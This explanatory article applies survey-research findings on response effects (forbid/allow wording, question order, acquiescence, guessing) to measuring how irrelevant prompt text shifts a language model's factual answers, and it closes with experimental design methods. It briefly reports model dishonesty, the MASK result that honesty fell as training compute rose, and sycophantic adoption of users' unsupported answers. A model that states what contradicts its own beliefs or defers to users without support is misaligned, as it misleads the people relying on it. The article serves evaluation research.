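# How irrelevant changes to a prompt shift a language model's truthfulness: evidence and methods from survey research

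## What counts as an irrelevant addition, and what counts as a truthful answer?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text, and many people now use such programs to look up facts. The answer depends on the whole prompt, meaning all the text the model receives, not just the question. Text with no bearing on the question can turn a right answer wrong or a wrong answer right. Survey researchers have studied a similar problem in people since the 1940s. They use the term "response effect" for a change in answers that comes from how a question is asked rather than what it asks.

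The correct answer to "Which team came second in Group C of the 2018–19 UEFA Champions League?" is Liverpool. It is still Liverpool if an unrelated sentence, such as "The library closes at six on Fridays," comes before the question. The added sentence doesn't change the match results or the meaning of the question, and it doesn't help anyone choose between the four clubs in the group. A person who knew the answer would give the same one either way.

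Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, asked OpenAI's GPT-5.4 this question with the model's step-by-step reasoning switched off. Given the question alone, the model answered Liverpool and listed the correct final table. After a run of meaningless letter strings such as "grfogdm" and "cfkywa", it answered Napoli and moved Liverpool down to third. A flip is a change like this in the answer to one question between two versions of the prompt. Whether a single flip proves anything depends on how a model produces its answers.

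### How a model produces an answer

A model works in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, set out the cycle. From everything in the prompt, the model computes a score for each token in a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. A decoder picks one token, which joins the text, and the model computes a fresh set of scores from the longer text. If zᵢ is the score of token i and T is the temperature, a setting that the operator can adjust, the probability of token i is

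pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Suppose there are only two possible continuations, one leading to "Liverpool" with a score of 2 and one leading to "Napoli" with a score of 1. Their probabilities are 0.73 and 0.27 at temperature 1, and 0.88 and 0.12 at temperature 0.5. At temperature 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the decoder takes the token with the highest score.

At any temperature above zero, the decoder draws each token at random according to these probabilities, so the same question can get different answers. At temperature 1, the imaginary model would name Napoli about five times in twenty even without irrelevant text. Each token also affects the ones drawn after it. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which GPT-5.4 was asked for 22 / 2 + 9, and the correct option was 20. The response opened with the wrong option, 19, both with and without irrelevant text. Without the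 irrelevant text, the model then worked through the sum and corrected its answer to 20, but with it, the model wrote that 11 + 9 = 19 and stopped.

Temperature zero does not remove all the variation. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) describes this setting as deterministic in theory. In practice, Hydari and Iqbal explain, a commercial service processes many requests together, and batch composition, numerical precision and hardware routines can all slightly change the probabilities before the decoder picks a token. These changes matter less for a model whose probabilities are close to 0 or 1, according to *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), which compares several processors, batch sizes and models.

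An irrelevant addition can therefore change only the probability of an answer. If the model answers Liverpool once without the addition and Napoli once with it, the probability of Liverpool may have fallen from 0.95 to 0.10, or it may have stayed at 0.73 and the second answer was an unlucky draw. A single pair of answers can't distinguish these cases, so experimenters ask the model each version of a question many times.

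### Accuracy, truthfulness, honesty and calibration

Accuracy is the share of a model's answers that are correct. Truthfulness is whether a model's statement is true, whatever the model internally represents. Honesty is whether the statement matches what the model internally represents as true. Calibration is how closely the model's confidence matches how often it is right.

Suppose a model internally represents Napoli as the runner-up, when Liverpool actually came second. If asked directly, it answers "Napoli", which is honest but false. When asked to write a cheerful press release for a Liverpool supporters' club, it writes that Liverpool came second. That statement is true, but it is dishonest because it contradicts the model's internal representation. If the same model answers ten football questions with 90% confidence in each and gets six right, its accuracy is 0.6 and its calibration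 is poor, but neither result shows whether any answer was honest.

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to check what a model "internally represents". It defines a model's belief as the answer the model gives to neutral questions, without pressure to deceive, provided that this answer agrees with its responses to related questions. A lie is a statement that departs from this belief and that the speaker intends someone to accept. The paper measures accuracy by comparing the belief with the truth, whereas most benchmarks compare the answer with the truth. Across 27 models, it found that accuracy rose with the computing power spent on training (rank correlation 0.87), while honesty fell (−0.60). Those models date from early 2025 or before, so the figures may not hold for current ones. If a model names Liverpool in one neutral prompt and Napoli in the next, it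 may have no settled belief, in which case neither answer would count as a lie under this definition.

Calibration needs a number for confidence. Researchers use the probability that the model assigns to its answer, a percentage that it states on request, or the share of repeated answers that agree. To compute the expected calibration error (ECE), they sort N answers into groups of similar confidence and compare confidence with accuracy inside each group:

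ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × |accₘ − confₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of answers in group m, accₘ is the share of them that are correct, and confₘ is their average confidence. The Brier score, which takes its name from the meteorologist Glenn Brier, does without groups:

Brier = (1 / N) × Σᵢ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

In this formula, cᵢ is the confidence in answer i, and yᵢ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower values are better for both measures.

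ECE and the Brier score can rank models very differently. The ten football answers at 90% confidence, with six right, have an ECE of 0.30 and a Brier score of 0.33. If the model lowers its confidence to 60% on every answer, ECE drops to a perfect 0 and the Brier score to 0.24, although a user still cannot tell which six answers to trust. A model with 90% confidence in the six right answers and 10% in the four wrong ones has an ECE of 0.10 and a Brier score of 0.01. This model is by far the most useful of the three, but ECE ranks it below the one that gives 60% to every answer.

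Real models show a similar pattern. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (Wu, Jiang and Aragam, 2026) compared four ways of estimating confidence on a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, averaging over 16 models. The models' self-reported confidence had the second-best ECE, at 0.191. But the probability that a right answer had a higher self-reported confidence than a wrong one was only 0.542, compared with 0.5 by chance.

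ECE, the Brier score and accuracy are all averages over many questions. If irrelevant text makes one answer wrong and corrects another that has the same confidence, all three can remain unchanged. A researcher has to compare the two versions question by question to detect this.

### Three tests of irrelevance

Zhang and colleagues call text irrelevant when it contains no evidence that bears on the task. Wu and colleagues require added text to be "content-neutral", so that it does not reveal, support, contradict or otherwise change the correct answer. These definitions run together several conditions that come apart in hard cases, and it helps to separate them:

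- The correct answer stays the same.
- The text gives no evidence about the answer. For a reader with ordinary background knowledge, P(answer | question, text) = P(answer | question) for every possible answer.
- A competent reader would disregard the text when answering.

Each condition excludes additions that the others can allow. "Count home matches only" changes which answer is correct, though it gives no evidence about who came second in the full table. "Napoli finished second" is false and doesn't change the correct answer, but it still counts as evidence. "Reply as a Napoli fan who never accepted the result" neither changes the final table nor gives evidence about it, but a competent reader would act on it.

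Random letter strings clearly count as irrelevant. Zhang and colleagues built theirs from three to eight random letters and threw out any that were too common in English. Random real words are almost as certain to be irrelevant, but a long enough list will eventually contain a relevant name, a caveat Zhang and colleagues also make about the random words and webpages they tried.

A polite phrase such as "Thank you for your help" also counts as irrelevant, at least for a question with one short answer. Experiments described by Kalton and Schuman (1982) in *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses* give some reason for caution with other questions. When interviewers added redundant remarks such as "This is something we ask everyone in the survey" to a question about health problems, respondents reported more health events. The original researchers suggested, among other explanations, that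 people took the question's length as a sign of its importance. Such remarks contain no evidence about anyone's health, but a listener can reasonably take them as a hint about how hard to try. It is therefore doubtful that a competent reader would disregard them when the answer is an open-ended list.

An earlier question counts as an irrelevant addition if it has no bearing on the question being tested. Zhang and colleagues added 20 earlier questions from the same benchmark to some prompts, along with the model's own answers. One asked for the mode of a list of numbers, which is irrelevant to a question about European football. An earlier question about which clubs reached the knockout stage would not count as irrelevant, because its answer would rule out some possible answers to the football question.

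It is harder to judge whether added text is irrelevant when it is on the same topic as the question. Wu and colleagues asked which EP the singer Rosalía released in 2019, and put the sentence "An artist might release an EP during any year of their career" before the question. The sentence is true of every artist, so it doesn't point to any particular answer. To check their additions, they ran 26 models on a statistics test, 30 times per question with added text and 30 times without, and found that the differences in correct answers centred near zero. They acknowledge that this does not prove each addition neutral. The check is weaker than they acknowledge, because additions that leaked answers and additions that misled the models could cancel out and give the same result, so someone still has to read the added sentences.

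Whether an addition is irrelevant depends on the question as well as on the added text. "I am a nurse" passes all three tests when placed before the Champions League question. Even "I am a football statistician" passes, because it asserts nothing about Group C. But if the question is "What does ACL stand for?", the user's occupation can settle what the question means. The correct answer is anterior cruciate ligament for a knee surgeon and access control list for a network engineer. An occupation can also properly change how much detail or jargon an answer contains. It is irrelevant only to the facts in the answer to a question that already has one clear meaning.

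### Why a user's opinion is not irrelevant

Adding "I think it was Napoli" to a prompt leaves the correct answer unchanged but fails the evidence test. People's beliefs are right more often than chance on most subjects, so a stated belief carries some information. *BASIL* (2025), a method for measuring models' deference to users, treats a user's belief as evidence for this reason. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, agree that the belief is information, though weakly supported. They add that whether a model should revise its answer depends on the support available at the time, not on whether the revised answer turns out to be right.

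Some invented numbers show how much revision is reasonable. Let a model start with a probability of 0.70 for Liverpool and 0.30 for Napoli. Suppose that users who volunteer a guess say "Napoli" 60% of the time when Napoli is correct and 30% of the time when Liverpool is. By Bayes' rule, the probability of Napoli after hearing the guess is

(0.30 × 0.60) / (0.30 × 0.60 + 0.70 × 0.30) = 0.46

The model should become less sure of Liverpool but still choose it if it has to choose. If its probabilities don't change at all, it is ignoring information, and if it confidently switches to Napoli, it is giving the guess too much weight. So a change in the answer's probability is not in itself a fault here, although it would be after random letters.

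Models respond to claims somewhat as if they were evidence. Shapira and colleagues attached claims in favour of wrong answers to multiple-choice questions, and four leading models adopted those answers more often when the source was said to have a better track record. In a further comparison, half the claims were correct and were attached to questions that the model had at first got wrong. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's answer in 21% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 78%. When the same suggestion came from a source described as reliable, the rates rose to 27% and 98%. If a test counted every change after a user's opinion as a failure, Opus 5 would score much better than Sonnet 5, but the test would not show how often Opus 5 failed to adopt well-supported corrections.

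A narrower comparison, which keeps the claim fixed and changes only who holds it, can still isolate something close to a response effect. *BASIL* separates the effect of a third party's belief from the further effect of attributing that belief to the user. Shapira and colleagues found that models followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than when it came from a neutral third party. This comparison is imperfect, since a user who bothers to state a view may know more than an anonymous stranger.

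### Added text, rewording and the presentation of options

Irrelevant changes to a prompt fall into three groups. Added text goes around the question and leaves its wording unchanged. Equivalent rewording changes the question's wording but keeps its meaning, as in "Who were the runners-up in Group C?" Changed presentation of the options alters only their order, labels or layout.

Each family of changes needs its own check. Added text has to pass the three tests above. Reworded questions have to keep the same meaning, which is hard to ensure. For example, "Which team was second to qualify from Group C?" may fail as a paraphrase because it could be read as a question about the date on which a club secured its place. Wu and colleagues warn that paraphrases written by language models can change meaning in this way, so a changed answer may be a correct response to a changed question. Reordering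 the options is the least disputable change because the choices stay the same and only the letter of the right one moves, unless an option refers to others by letter, such as "both A and B".

### Response effects and the split ballot

Sudman and Bradburn (1974), in *Response Effects in Surveys*, defined a response effect as the amount of error in an answer that is associated with a factor such as faulty memory or a misunderstood question. That definition assumes there is a true answer, and for attitudes they preferred to speak only of variability. The broader definition, a change in answers caused by how a question is asked, covers both factual questions and attitudes. Researchers measure this change with a split-ballot experiment, in which they give randomly chosen groups different forms of the same item and compare the groups' answers. An item is the underlying question, and a form is one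 version of it, including its wording, answer options and surrounding text. Kalton and Schuman point out that this comparison tests the consistency of opinions, not their validity. It can show that the form matters, but usually not which form is best. A factual question has a true answer, so an experimenter with an answer key can also see whether changing the form made the answers more or less accurate.

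## What did split-ballot experiments find about people?

The best-known split-ballot experiment appeared in 1941. Donald Rugg asked one group of Americans, "Do you think the United States should allow public speeches against democracy?" He asked a second group the same question with "forbid" in place of "allow". Macmillan's *It Depends How You Ask*, a textbook figure, reproduces both texts. According to *Forbid/Allow Asymmetry in Persuasion*, 75% would not allow the speeches and only 54% would forbid them, so changing one verb moved the result by 21 percentage points. The two shares should have been about the same, because anyone who would not allow the speeches should be willing to forbid them.

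Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser confirmed the asymmetry in their 1981 book on survey questions. A 2014 project, *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, repeated Rugg's experiment and 12 others in 36 samples totaling 6,344 participants. *Lack of replication or generalization?* (Silber, Tvinnereim and colleagues, 2022) reports that the forbid/allow effect reappeared in these replications, which covered ten countries and seven languages.

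The 21-point gap doesn't necessarily mean that anyone's attitude changed. *The meanings of 'yes' and 'no'* attributes it to how people turn an attitude into an answer. On that account, the two groups feel the same about the speeches, but "yes, forbid" is a stronger statement than "no, don't allow", so neither form of the question is more valid.

### Earlier questions: assimilation and contrast

In 1948 Herbert Hyman and Paul Sheatsley asked Americans whether the United States should admit Communist reporters and let them report to their home countries. Only 37% agreed. In another group, interviewers first asked whether a Communist country such as Russia should admit American reporters, and 73% then agreed to admit the Communist ones. People who had just said American reporters should be admitted apparently found it awkward to refuse Communist reporters the same right. The question about American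 reporters is a borderline case by the tests of irrelevance set out earlier, because it raises a point about fairness that a competent reader might consider but gives no evidence about what the United States should do.

In a 1997 poll, Gallup asked whether Bill Clinton and Al Gore were honest and trustworthy, and reversed the order of the two names for half the sample. When Clinton's name came first, 50% said he was, compared with 57% when it followed Gore's. Gore got 68% when his name came first and 60% when it followed Clinton's. Each man's rating moved towards the other's when he was named second, which researchers call assimilation. Gore's lead was 18 points between the ratings each man got when named first, but only 3 points between those they got when named second.

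Contrast is movement away from the earlier answer. Kalton and Schuman describe a British experiment with one question about driving standards in general and another about young drivers. When the general question came first, 34% said that standards had fallen, compared with 27% when it came second. Some respondents may have subtracted the young drivers they had just judged and answered about everyone else. The whole shift came from people aged 45 or over, among whom it was 12 points. *Contrast effects and subtraction in part-whole questions* also reports this kind of subtraction, among 1,699 adults in Oregon and Idaho who answered questions about their local and state economies. Moore (2002), in *Measuring New Types of Question-Order Effects*, added two more patterns, in which both answers rise or both fall when each question is asked second.

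It is hard to predict which pattern will appear. In a 2011 American study, Steven Van de Walle and Gregg Van Ryzin found that people were less satisfied with local government overall if they had first rated specific services. In *Question order bias revisited*, Thau, Mikkelsen and colleagues (2021) found the reverse in a preregistered experiment in Denmark. They surveyed 460 people whose organisations had received grants from a government agency, and overall satisfaction was higher when the specific ratings came first. They think the most likely reason is that the Danish survey asked about several aspects of one service, which encourages assimilation, while the American one listed separate services, which encourages contrast. They proposed this explanation after seeing the results, so it still needs to be tested. An embezzlement scandal hit the agency during the fieldwork, but it affected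 satisfaction less than the question order did.

Order effects may also depend on how far apart the questions are. Schuman and colleagues found an order effect between two adjacent questions about abortion. In their first results, the effect seemed to disappear when they put unrelated questions between the two, though Kalton and Schuman wanted a replication before relying on this.

### Option order, agreement and "don't know"

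The order of the options within a question can also affect answers. For example, an interviewer might ask, "Which is the more important problem facing the country: unemployment or crime?" and reverse the two problems for half the sample. *Response Order Effects in Dichotomous Categorical Questions Presented Orally* (Holbrook, Krosnick and colleagues, 2007) covers 548 experiments of this kind from Gallup telephone polls between 1995 and 2000. On average, an option's share of answers was 2.19 percentage points higher when it was read last. About 19% of the experiments showed a statistically significant advantage for the last option and about 2% for the first.

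The other four-fifths of the experiments showed no significant effect, but that is weak evidence that order made no difference in them. The average experiment had 853 respondents, or about 427 per form. With groups of that size, the difference between two percentages near 50 has a standard error of roughly 3.4 points, so a 2-point effect usually won't be significant in one poll, and it took hundreds of experiments to measure it.

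The advantage of the last option was larger when the question was hard to understand, when the options were full sentences, and when many questions had come before. It was smaller when the interviewer first asked a question that sounded complete, such as "How do you feel about President Bill Clinton?", and then read out the options. Printed options may favour the first one instead. Kalton and Schuman found a slight tendency for people to choose the first option when they could read the list. They also cite four experiments with spoken options in which the first option gained, if anything, around 2%, so even spoken options don't always favour the last one.

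Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever its content, usually has a larger effect. Schuman and Presser asked one group whether they agreed that "individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime and lawlessness", and showed another group the same statement with the two causes swapped. In the first group, 59.6% blamed individuals by agreeing, but only 43.2% of the second group did so by disagreeing. A clear majority of each group therefore agreed with the statement they saw, although the two statements were opposites.

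People also give opinions about things they have never heard of. Schuman and Presser asked about two proposed laws that hardly anyone could have known of, and 30% of respondents took a position. When the question offered "no opinion" as a choice, the share fell to 10% or less. Those bills were real, but George Bishop and colleagues got similar results with an issue they had made up. A stronger remedy is a filter, a preliminary question such as "Do you have an opinion on this?" Filters typically raised the share of "don't know" answers by 20 to 25 percentage points, and by much more on an unfamiliar topic. Among people who still gave an opinion, the balance between the two sides usually stayed about the same.

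### Questions with a correct answer

Researchers usually test language models on questions that have a correct answer, so the closest human evidence comes from questions about facts, such as household income. In an experiment by William Locander and John Burton, telephone interviewers asked one group whether their family income was more than $5,000, then more than $7,500, and so on until the respondent said no. They asked another group whether it was more than $25,000 and worked downwards until the respondent said yes. An income of $15,000 or more was reported by 37.5% of the first group and 63.7% of the second. The true percentages wouldn't differ by 26 points between comparable groups, so at least one form of the question produced many wrong answers, though the experiment can't show which without pay records.

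Earlier questions can also improve factual answers. The US National Crime Survey asked people whether they had been victims of crime. A random half of the adults first answered a long series of questions about neighbourhood safety, the police and crime news. This half reported about 20% more personal crimes and 13% more property crimes than the other half. The extra incidents were mostly minor, such as thefts of less than $50, and analysts concluded that the earlier questions had led to more complete reporting. Kalton and Schuman mention that respondents may instead have worked out what the interviewer wanted to hear about and supplied it.

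True-or-false questions about public events resemble a test of a model even more closely. Hill and Roberts (2025) corrected part of their 2023 study, in which they asked people in the United States and China 53 questions about political facts, rumours and conspiracy theories. For each question, respondents saw at random either the original statement, such as "Pope Francis endorsed Donald Trump", or its negation, "Pope Francis DID NOT endorse Donald Trump". If the form had no effect, the share of people who accepted a statement should equal the share who rejected its negation. On 52 of the 53 questions, a larger share accepted the statement than rejected the negation.

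Whether a habit of agreeing raises or lowers accuracy depends on whether the statement is true. In October 2016 the director of the FBI told Congress about newly discovered emails connected with Hillary Clinton. When survey respondents read that he had done so, 64% correctly answered that the statement was true, but only 22% correctly answered "false" when they read that he had not. Adding the word "not" therefore lowered measured knowledge of the same fact by 42 points. With a false rumour, the same habit makes people look misinformed when they see the rumour and well informed when they see its negation. A quiz with equal numbers of true and false statements could hide the habit completely, because gains on the true statements would offset losses on the false ones.

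Hill and Roberts suggest a correction. Let b be the share of people who really believe the statement and δ the size of the acquiescence. Then

share who accept the statement = b + δ
share who reject its negation = b − δ

The average of the two shares gives b, and half their difference gives δ. For the FBI question, b is 43% and δ is 21 points. This calculation assumes that people are as prone to agree with the negation as with the statement, which the study did not test.

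Acquiescence varied widely between questions. Americans gave nearly the same answers to both forms of a question on whether the Chinese government had created the coronavirus as a weapon. Chinese respondents differed by 43 points between the two forms of a question on whether Barack Obama was born abroad, a rumour few of them probably knew well. A question on whether the US government planned the attacks of September 11 showed a 12.5-point effect in the opposite direction. Poorly matched negations don't explain the general pattern, because acquiescence averaged 8.9 points on the 35 questions where adding or removing "not" was enough and 7.3 on the rest. The effect also persisted on factual questions when respondents could earn money for correct answers.

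The 2025 correction concerned education. The survey company had used −3105 as the code for "none of the above" on an eight-level education scale, and 14 of the 2,055 respondents had that code. Hill and Roberts had treated the codes as numbers, so these 14 people dominated the result. Without them, the finding that less educated people acquiesce more reversed, and people who reported a postgraduate degree acquiesced most. *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias*, a reply to the study, tested this odd result with two new surveys in August 2025, one of 2,193 respondents on the original online platform and one of 3,036 on a panel with stricter quality control.

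The original platform again showed more acquiescence among highly educated respondents, but the better panel showed no relation between acquiescence and education. One new question asked about the rumour that immigrants in Springfield, Ohio, were eating pets. Among people on the original platform who claimed a postgraduate degree, answers differed by nearly 25 points between the two forms. On the better panel, no education group showed a significant difference. The reply concludes that careless and fraudulent respondents had produced the link with education, and that attention checks did not remove all of them.

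The choice of panel also changes the estimate of acquiescence. The average gap between the two forms was 14.7 points in the 2020 survey and 11.7 on the same platform in 2025, but only 4.9 on the better panel. So more than half of the apparent effect may have come from who was answering and how little they cared. The remaining 5 points are still a clear response effect.

Guessing causes a different problem. Suppose that a proportion k of respondents know the answer and everyone else picks blindly among m options. The proportion of correct answers will be

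correct = k + (1 − k) / m

If 40% of people know a fact and the rest guess at random, 70% will answer correctly when there are two options and 55% when there are four. If everyone who doesn't know chooses a "don't know" option instead, the figure is 40%. In this example, the form of the question alone changes measured knowledge by 30 points. Forms that raise the figure are common. Robert Luskin and colleagues examined 180 media polls in 2018 and found that fewer than 9% offered a "don't know" or "not sure" option, while about half of the questions had only two options.

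The formula is too simple because people don't guess at random. Someone who doesn't know what happened to unemployment under President Biden may think Democrats manage the economy badly and so guess that it rose. That answer looks like a false belief about unemployment, but the person inferred it from a political opinion. If unemployment had risen, the same guess would have looked like knowledge.

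Offering "don't know" also has a drawback, because people differ in how willing they are to choose it. In the 2020 survey, respondents with no more than a high-school education chose "not sure" about 45% of the time, and those with a postgraduate degree about 32%. Some of that difference must reflect knowledge, but some may reflect reluctance to admit ignorance, and the two are hard to separate. The option doesn't eliminate acquiescence either. On the better panel in 2025, *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias* found the largest gaps between the two forms when "not sure" was available.

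Asking people how certain they are is of limited help. *Measuring Misperceptions?* (Graham, 2023) found that even when people reported being 100% certain of falsehoods about climate change, vaccine side effects and deaths from COVID-19, their answers changed substantially from one survey to the next.

### How large and how general are the effects?

Most effects were smaller than the famous examples suggest. Rugg's 21-point effect and the reporter experiment's 36-point effect appear in textbooks partly because they are so large. The average effect of option order was about 2 points, and the effect of acquiescence on a good panel was about 5. Kalton and Schuman note that many experiments on question order found no effect, even when the questions were closely related. They conclude that damaging effects are "not rare" but don't affect every question in the same way.

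The reporter experiment shows that a real effect can look like a failed replication. The 2014 project repeated it in all 36 samples, usually with North Korea in place of the Communist countries. Silber and colleagues report that only 36% of the samples showed a significant effect in the expected direction. But the samples averaged 176 people, or 88 for each question order, and with groups that small a difference has to reach about 15 percentage points to be significant. When the project pooled the samples, the effect was highly significant, and the differences between samples were no larger than chance could explain.

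Some effects seem to depend on the country. In 1974 Schuman and Presser asked Americans about a person who wanted to make a speech against churches and religion. Of those asked whether he should "be allowed to speak", 65.8% said yes, compared with 71.7% of those asked whether he should "be allowed the freedom to speak". Silber and colleagues repeated the experiment between 2013 and 2015 with random samples of the general population in 11 countries, 23,370 people in total. They also noted which national anthems, as people usually sing them, contain the word "free" or "freedom".

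| Sample | Change in support when the question mentioned freedom (points) | "Free" or "freedom" in the anthem |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, first panel | +8.0 | Yes |
| Taiwan | +5.8 | Yes |
| Germany, second panel | +4.3 | Yes |
| Netherlands | +4.1 | Yes |
| United States, academic survey | +3.8 | Yes |
| Canada | +3.5 | Yes |
| United States, Gallup | +2.1 | Yes |
| Norway | +1.9 | No |
| Sweden | +1.2 | Yes |
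| Denmark | +0.5 | No |
| Iceland | −0.1 | No |
| United Kingdom | −0.2 | No |
| France | −0.9 | No |

The effect was statistically significant in five countries (the United States, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands and Taiwan) and not in the other six. It averaged 3.8 points in the countries whose anthems mention freedom and 0.2 points in the others. A more conventional measure, the importance people attached to freedom in the European Social Survey, also predicted the size of the effect, though only eight countries had the data. It is plausible that the word has an effect where people prize freedom. But the countries divide less sharply than the significance results suggest, because Norway's effect of 1.9 points, which was not significant, is close to the 2.8 points for the two American samples combined.

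There was also less room for the effect than in 1974. Even without the word "freedom", between 79% and 94% of people in each country supported letting the person speak. Mentioning freedom can't persuade people who would say yes anyway, and the effect did tend to be smaller where support without the word was higher.

Comparisons between groups often change less than the percentages do when the form of a question changes. The countries kept nearly the same order and spacing on the speech question whether or not it mentioned freedom (correlation 0.90). But this pattern is not reliable. Hill and Roberts looked at whether very conservative respondents were more likely to believe particular rumours, and on half of the questions, whether the result was significant depended on the form they used.

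### Do weak opinions or low knowledge make people more susceptible?

The form of a question may matter most to people who don't know or don't care about the topic, and some of the evidence fits this. *Not forbidding isn’t allowing*, which reports four experiments with 1,008 German adults, attributes the forbid/allow gap to indifferent people, who say no to both forbidding and allowing because they support neither. The large shifts among Chinese respondents on American rumours also suggest that unfamiliarity plays a part.

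The evidence on education is more mixed. Krosnick and Duane Alwin linked option-order effects to vocabulary scores in 1987. In the Gallup polls that Holbrook and colleagues analysed, the last option gained 2.9 points among people who had not finished high school, 2.6 among those who had, and 0.6 among those with some college education. Harder questions increased the effect in the first two groups but barely did so in the third. Age, which the researchers had expected to matter because working memory declines, made no difference. In the countries where the word "freedom" affected answers, the effect was 2.7 points weaker among highly educated people. Schuman and Presser saw no such pattern in their own experiments, but Sowmya Narayan and Krosnick reanalysed their data in 1996 and found larger effects among less educated people.

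The best current evidence on acquiescence to factual questions goes against the guess. In the better of the two 2025 panels, acquiescence was not related to education or to scores on a test of political knowledge, though the test had only four questions and could have missed a modest relation. In *American Endorsement of Conspiracy Theories Is Smaller Than You Think*, an interview published by IGCC, a University of California research institute, Hill said that strong conservatives and strong liberals acquiesced more than people with little interest in politics, even though one would expect them to have the firmest beliefs. That result is somewhat suspect because it comes from the same kind of low-quality panel that produced the false link with education.

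The Danish experiment is harder to dismiss because Thau and colleagues deliberately chose respondents who were unlikely to show an order effect. They had dealt with the agency recently, often at length, and they answered as professionals. The effect was still about as large as in earlier studies of the general public. The respondents knew the agency's services well, but probably few had an overall satisfaction score already in mind, so they may have had to work one out when asked.

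## How is a split-ballot experiment run on a language model?

Someone who has told an interviewer that the government should forbid a speech will probably remember that answer a minute later, when the interviewer asks whether the government should allow the speech. Survey researchers therefore usually give each form of the question to a different random group. Because nobody answers both forms, the experiment can't show whose answer would have changed with the wording.

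A language model has no memory of an earlier request unless some software copies it into the new prompt. An experimenter can send a bare question, then send it again with an irrelevant sentence in front, and neither answer will influence the other. People can't do this because, as Wang (2025) points out in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, they cannot completely forget their earlier thoughts. The experimenter can therefore send every item in every form and compare the forms item by item, so random groups are no longer necessary. Sending the requests in random order still makes sense, since a company may change its model or its servers during the experiment, and such a change shouldn't coincide with one of the forms.

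### What the experiment samples

In a typical split ballot, a thousand people answer one question, and researchers generalise from their answers to a population. In the model version, one model answers several hundred questions. Twenty repeated answers to one question are draws from the same probabilities, unlike answers from twenty respondents, so they show only how that model handles that question.

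The experimenter samples items, additions and answers, and each adds its own uncertainty. Suppose there are N items, M additions, and R answers to each item both with and without additions. The variance of the estimated mean change is then roughly

Var = σ²ᵢₜₑₘ / N + σ²ₐ / M + σ²ᵢₐ / (N × M) + 2σ²ᵣ / (N × R)

Here σ²ᵢₜₑₘ is the variance of the effect between items, σ²ₐ is its variance between additions, σ²ᵢₐ is the variance specific to each pairing of an item with an addition, and σ²ᵣ is the variance of a single answer. Collecting more answers for the same items and additions shrinks only the last term. The formula is adapted from *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026).

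Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, made 1.35 million calls to ten models about the same 20 moral dilemmas. Two of the dilemmas triggered refusals, which left 18 for the main comparisons. Huang treats the dilemma as the unit of inference and says that the calls provide "stable cell estimates, not degrees of freedom". Suppose that the effect of an addition to the prompt varies between items with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. With 20 items, the standard error of the mean effect is 20 / √20 = 4.5 points, even if there are enough calls to measure the effect on each item perfectly. With 500 items, the standard error falls to 0.9 points.

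The number of items matters less if the claim is only about those items. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, distinguish accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Wang's example of a fixed set is a driving test with published questions. A claim about that test needs to allow only for chance in the answers, but a claim about "factual questions" in general also has to allow for the choice of items.

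The value of asking each question several times also depends on what is being estimated. Messing measured accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and university subjects, and found that differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance. Collecting three answers per question gave an error 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as using the same number of calls to add first more questions and then more prompt wordings. Wang compared pairs of models on the same questions and found that random variation in a model's answers to the same question usually affected the comparison more than the choice of questions.

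These results are compatible. A hard question lowers accuracy both with and without an addition, so most of its difficulty cancels when the researcher subtracts one form's accuracy from the other's. The remaining difference can be mostly chance variation in single answers. An experiment on irrelevant text relies on this subtraction, so it probably needs repeated answers to each question more than an ordinary test does.

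### Designing the forms

The researcher first needs questions with a reliable answer key, drawn at random from the kind of question the conclusion will be about. They shouldn't be too hard, because if the model gets few right to begin with, irrelevant text can't make it get many more wrong. Zhang and colleagues, who took up to 500 questions from each of four tests, warn that GPT-4.1 looked stable on one test partly because it got only 3.8% right.

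Any single sentence may have some quirk, so each type of addition needs several examples. Zhang and colleagues used ten different runs of letter strings. Wu and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write their neutral sentences and, to avoid repeats, rejected any new sentence too close in meaning to one they already had. To set the cutoff, they had GPT-4.1 paraphrase 30 sentences 50 times each, then scored how close in meaning the paraphrases of each sentence were, with 1 as the maximum. About 95% of the pairs scored above 0.81, so they used that as the cutoff.

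After someone has read every addition beside the questions, a small pilot can reveal problems the reader missed, as long as the results are shown separately for each addition. An addition with an unusual effect is worth rereading, but dropping it only because it changed answers would be a mistake, since that is the effect under study.

A pilot can also reveal faults in the format. One of Messing's five prompt wordings left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many responses ran on until the length limit cut them off. Messing excluded that wording, and the other four accounted for only 2.7% of the variance. If the cut-off responses had counted as wrong answers, wording would have accounted for 70%.

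Long additions need a length-matched control. Suppose accuracy falls when a researcher puts a long webpage about gardening before each question. The page's content may be responsible, or any text of that length might have the same effect. The control is meaningless text of equal length in the same position. The change in accuracy from the bare question to the control shows the effect of extra text, and any further change with the webpage shows the effect of its content. Short additions can have controls too. For example, "I am a nurse" could be compared with an equally short sentence that doesn't mention the user.

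Zhang and colleagues made their letter strings, random tokens and webpages all 10,000 tokens long, so these three types are comparable. Their series of 20 earlier questions had no fixed length, so differences between it and the other three types could partly reflect length. The researchers counted tokens with one model's tokenizer. Other models split text differently, so for them the lengths match only approximately.

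Multiple-choice tests should counterbalance the order of the options, which means using each order equally often so that its effect cancels. *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (Kamal, Patwary and colleagues, 2026) compared seven kinds of prompt change and found that option order changed answers the most. With four options, four rotations put the right answer in each position once, while covering every possible order takes 24. Each order should appear equally often with and without the added text, or the effect of order will mix with the effect of that text.

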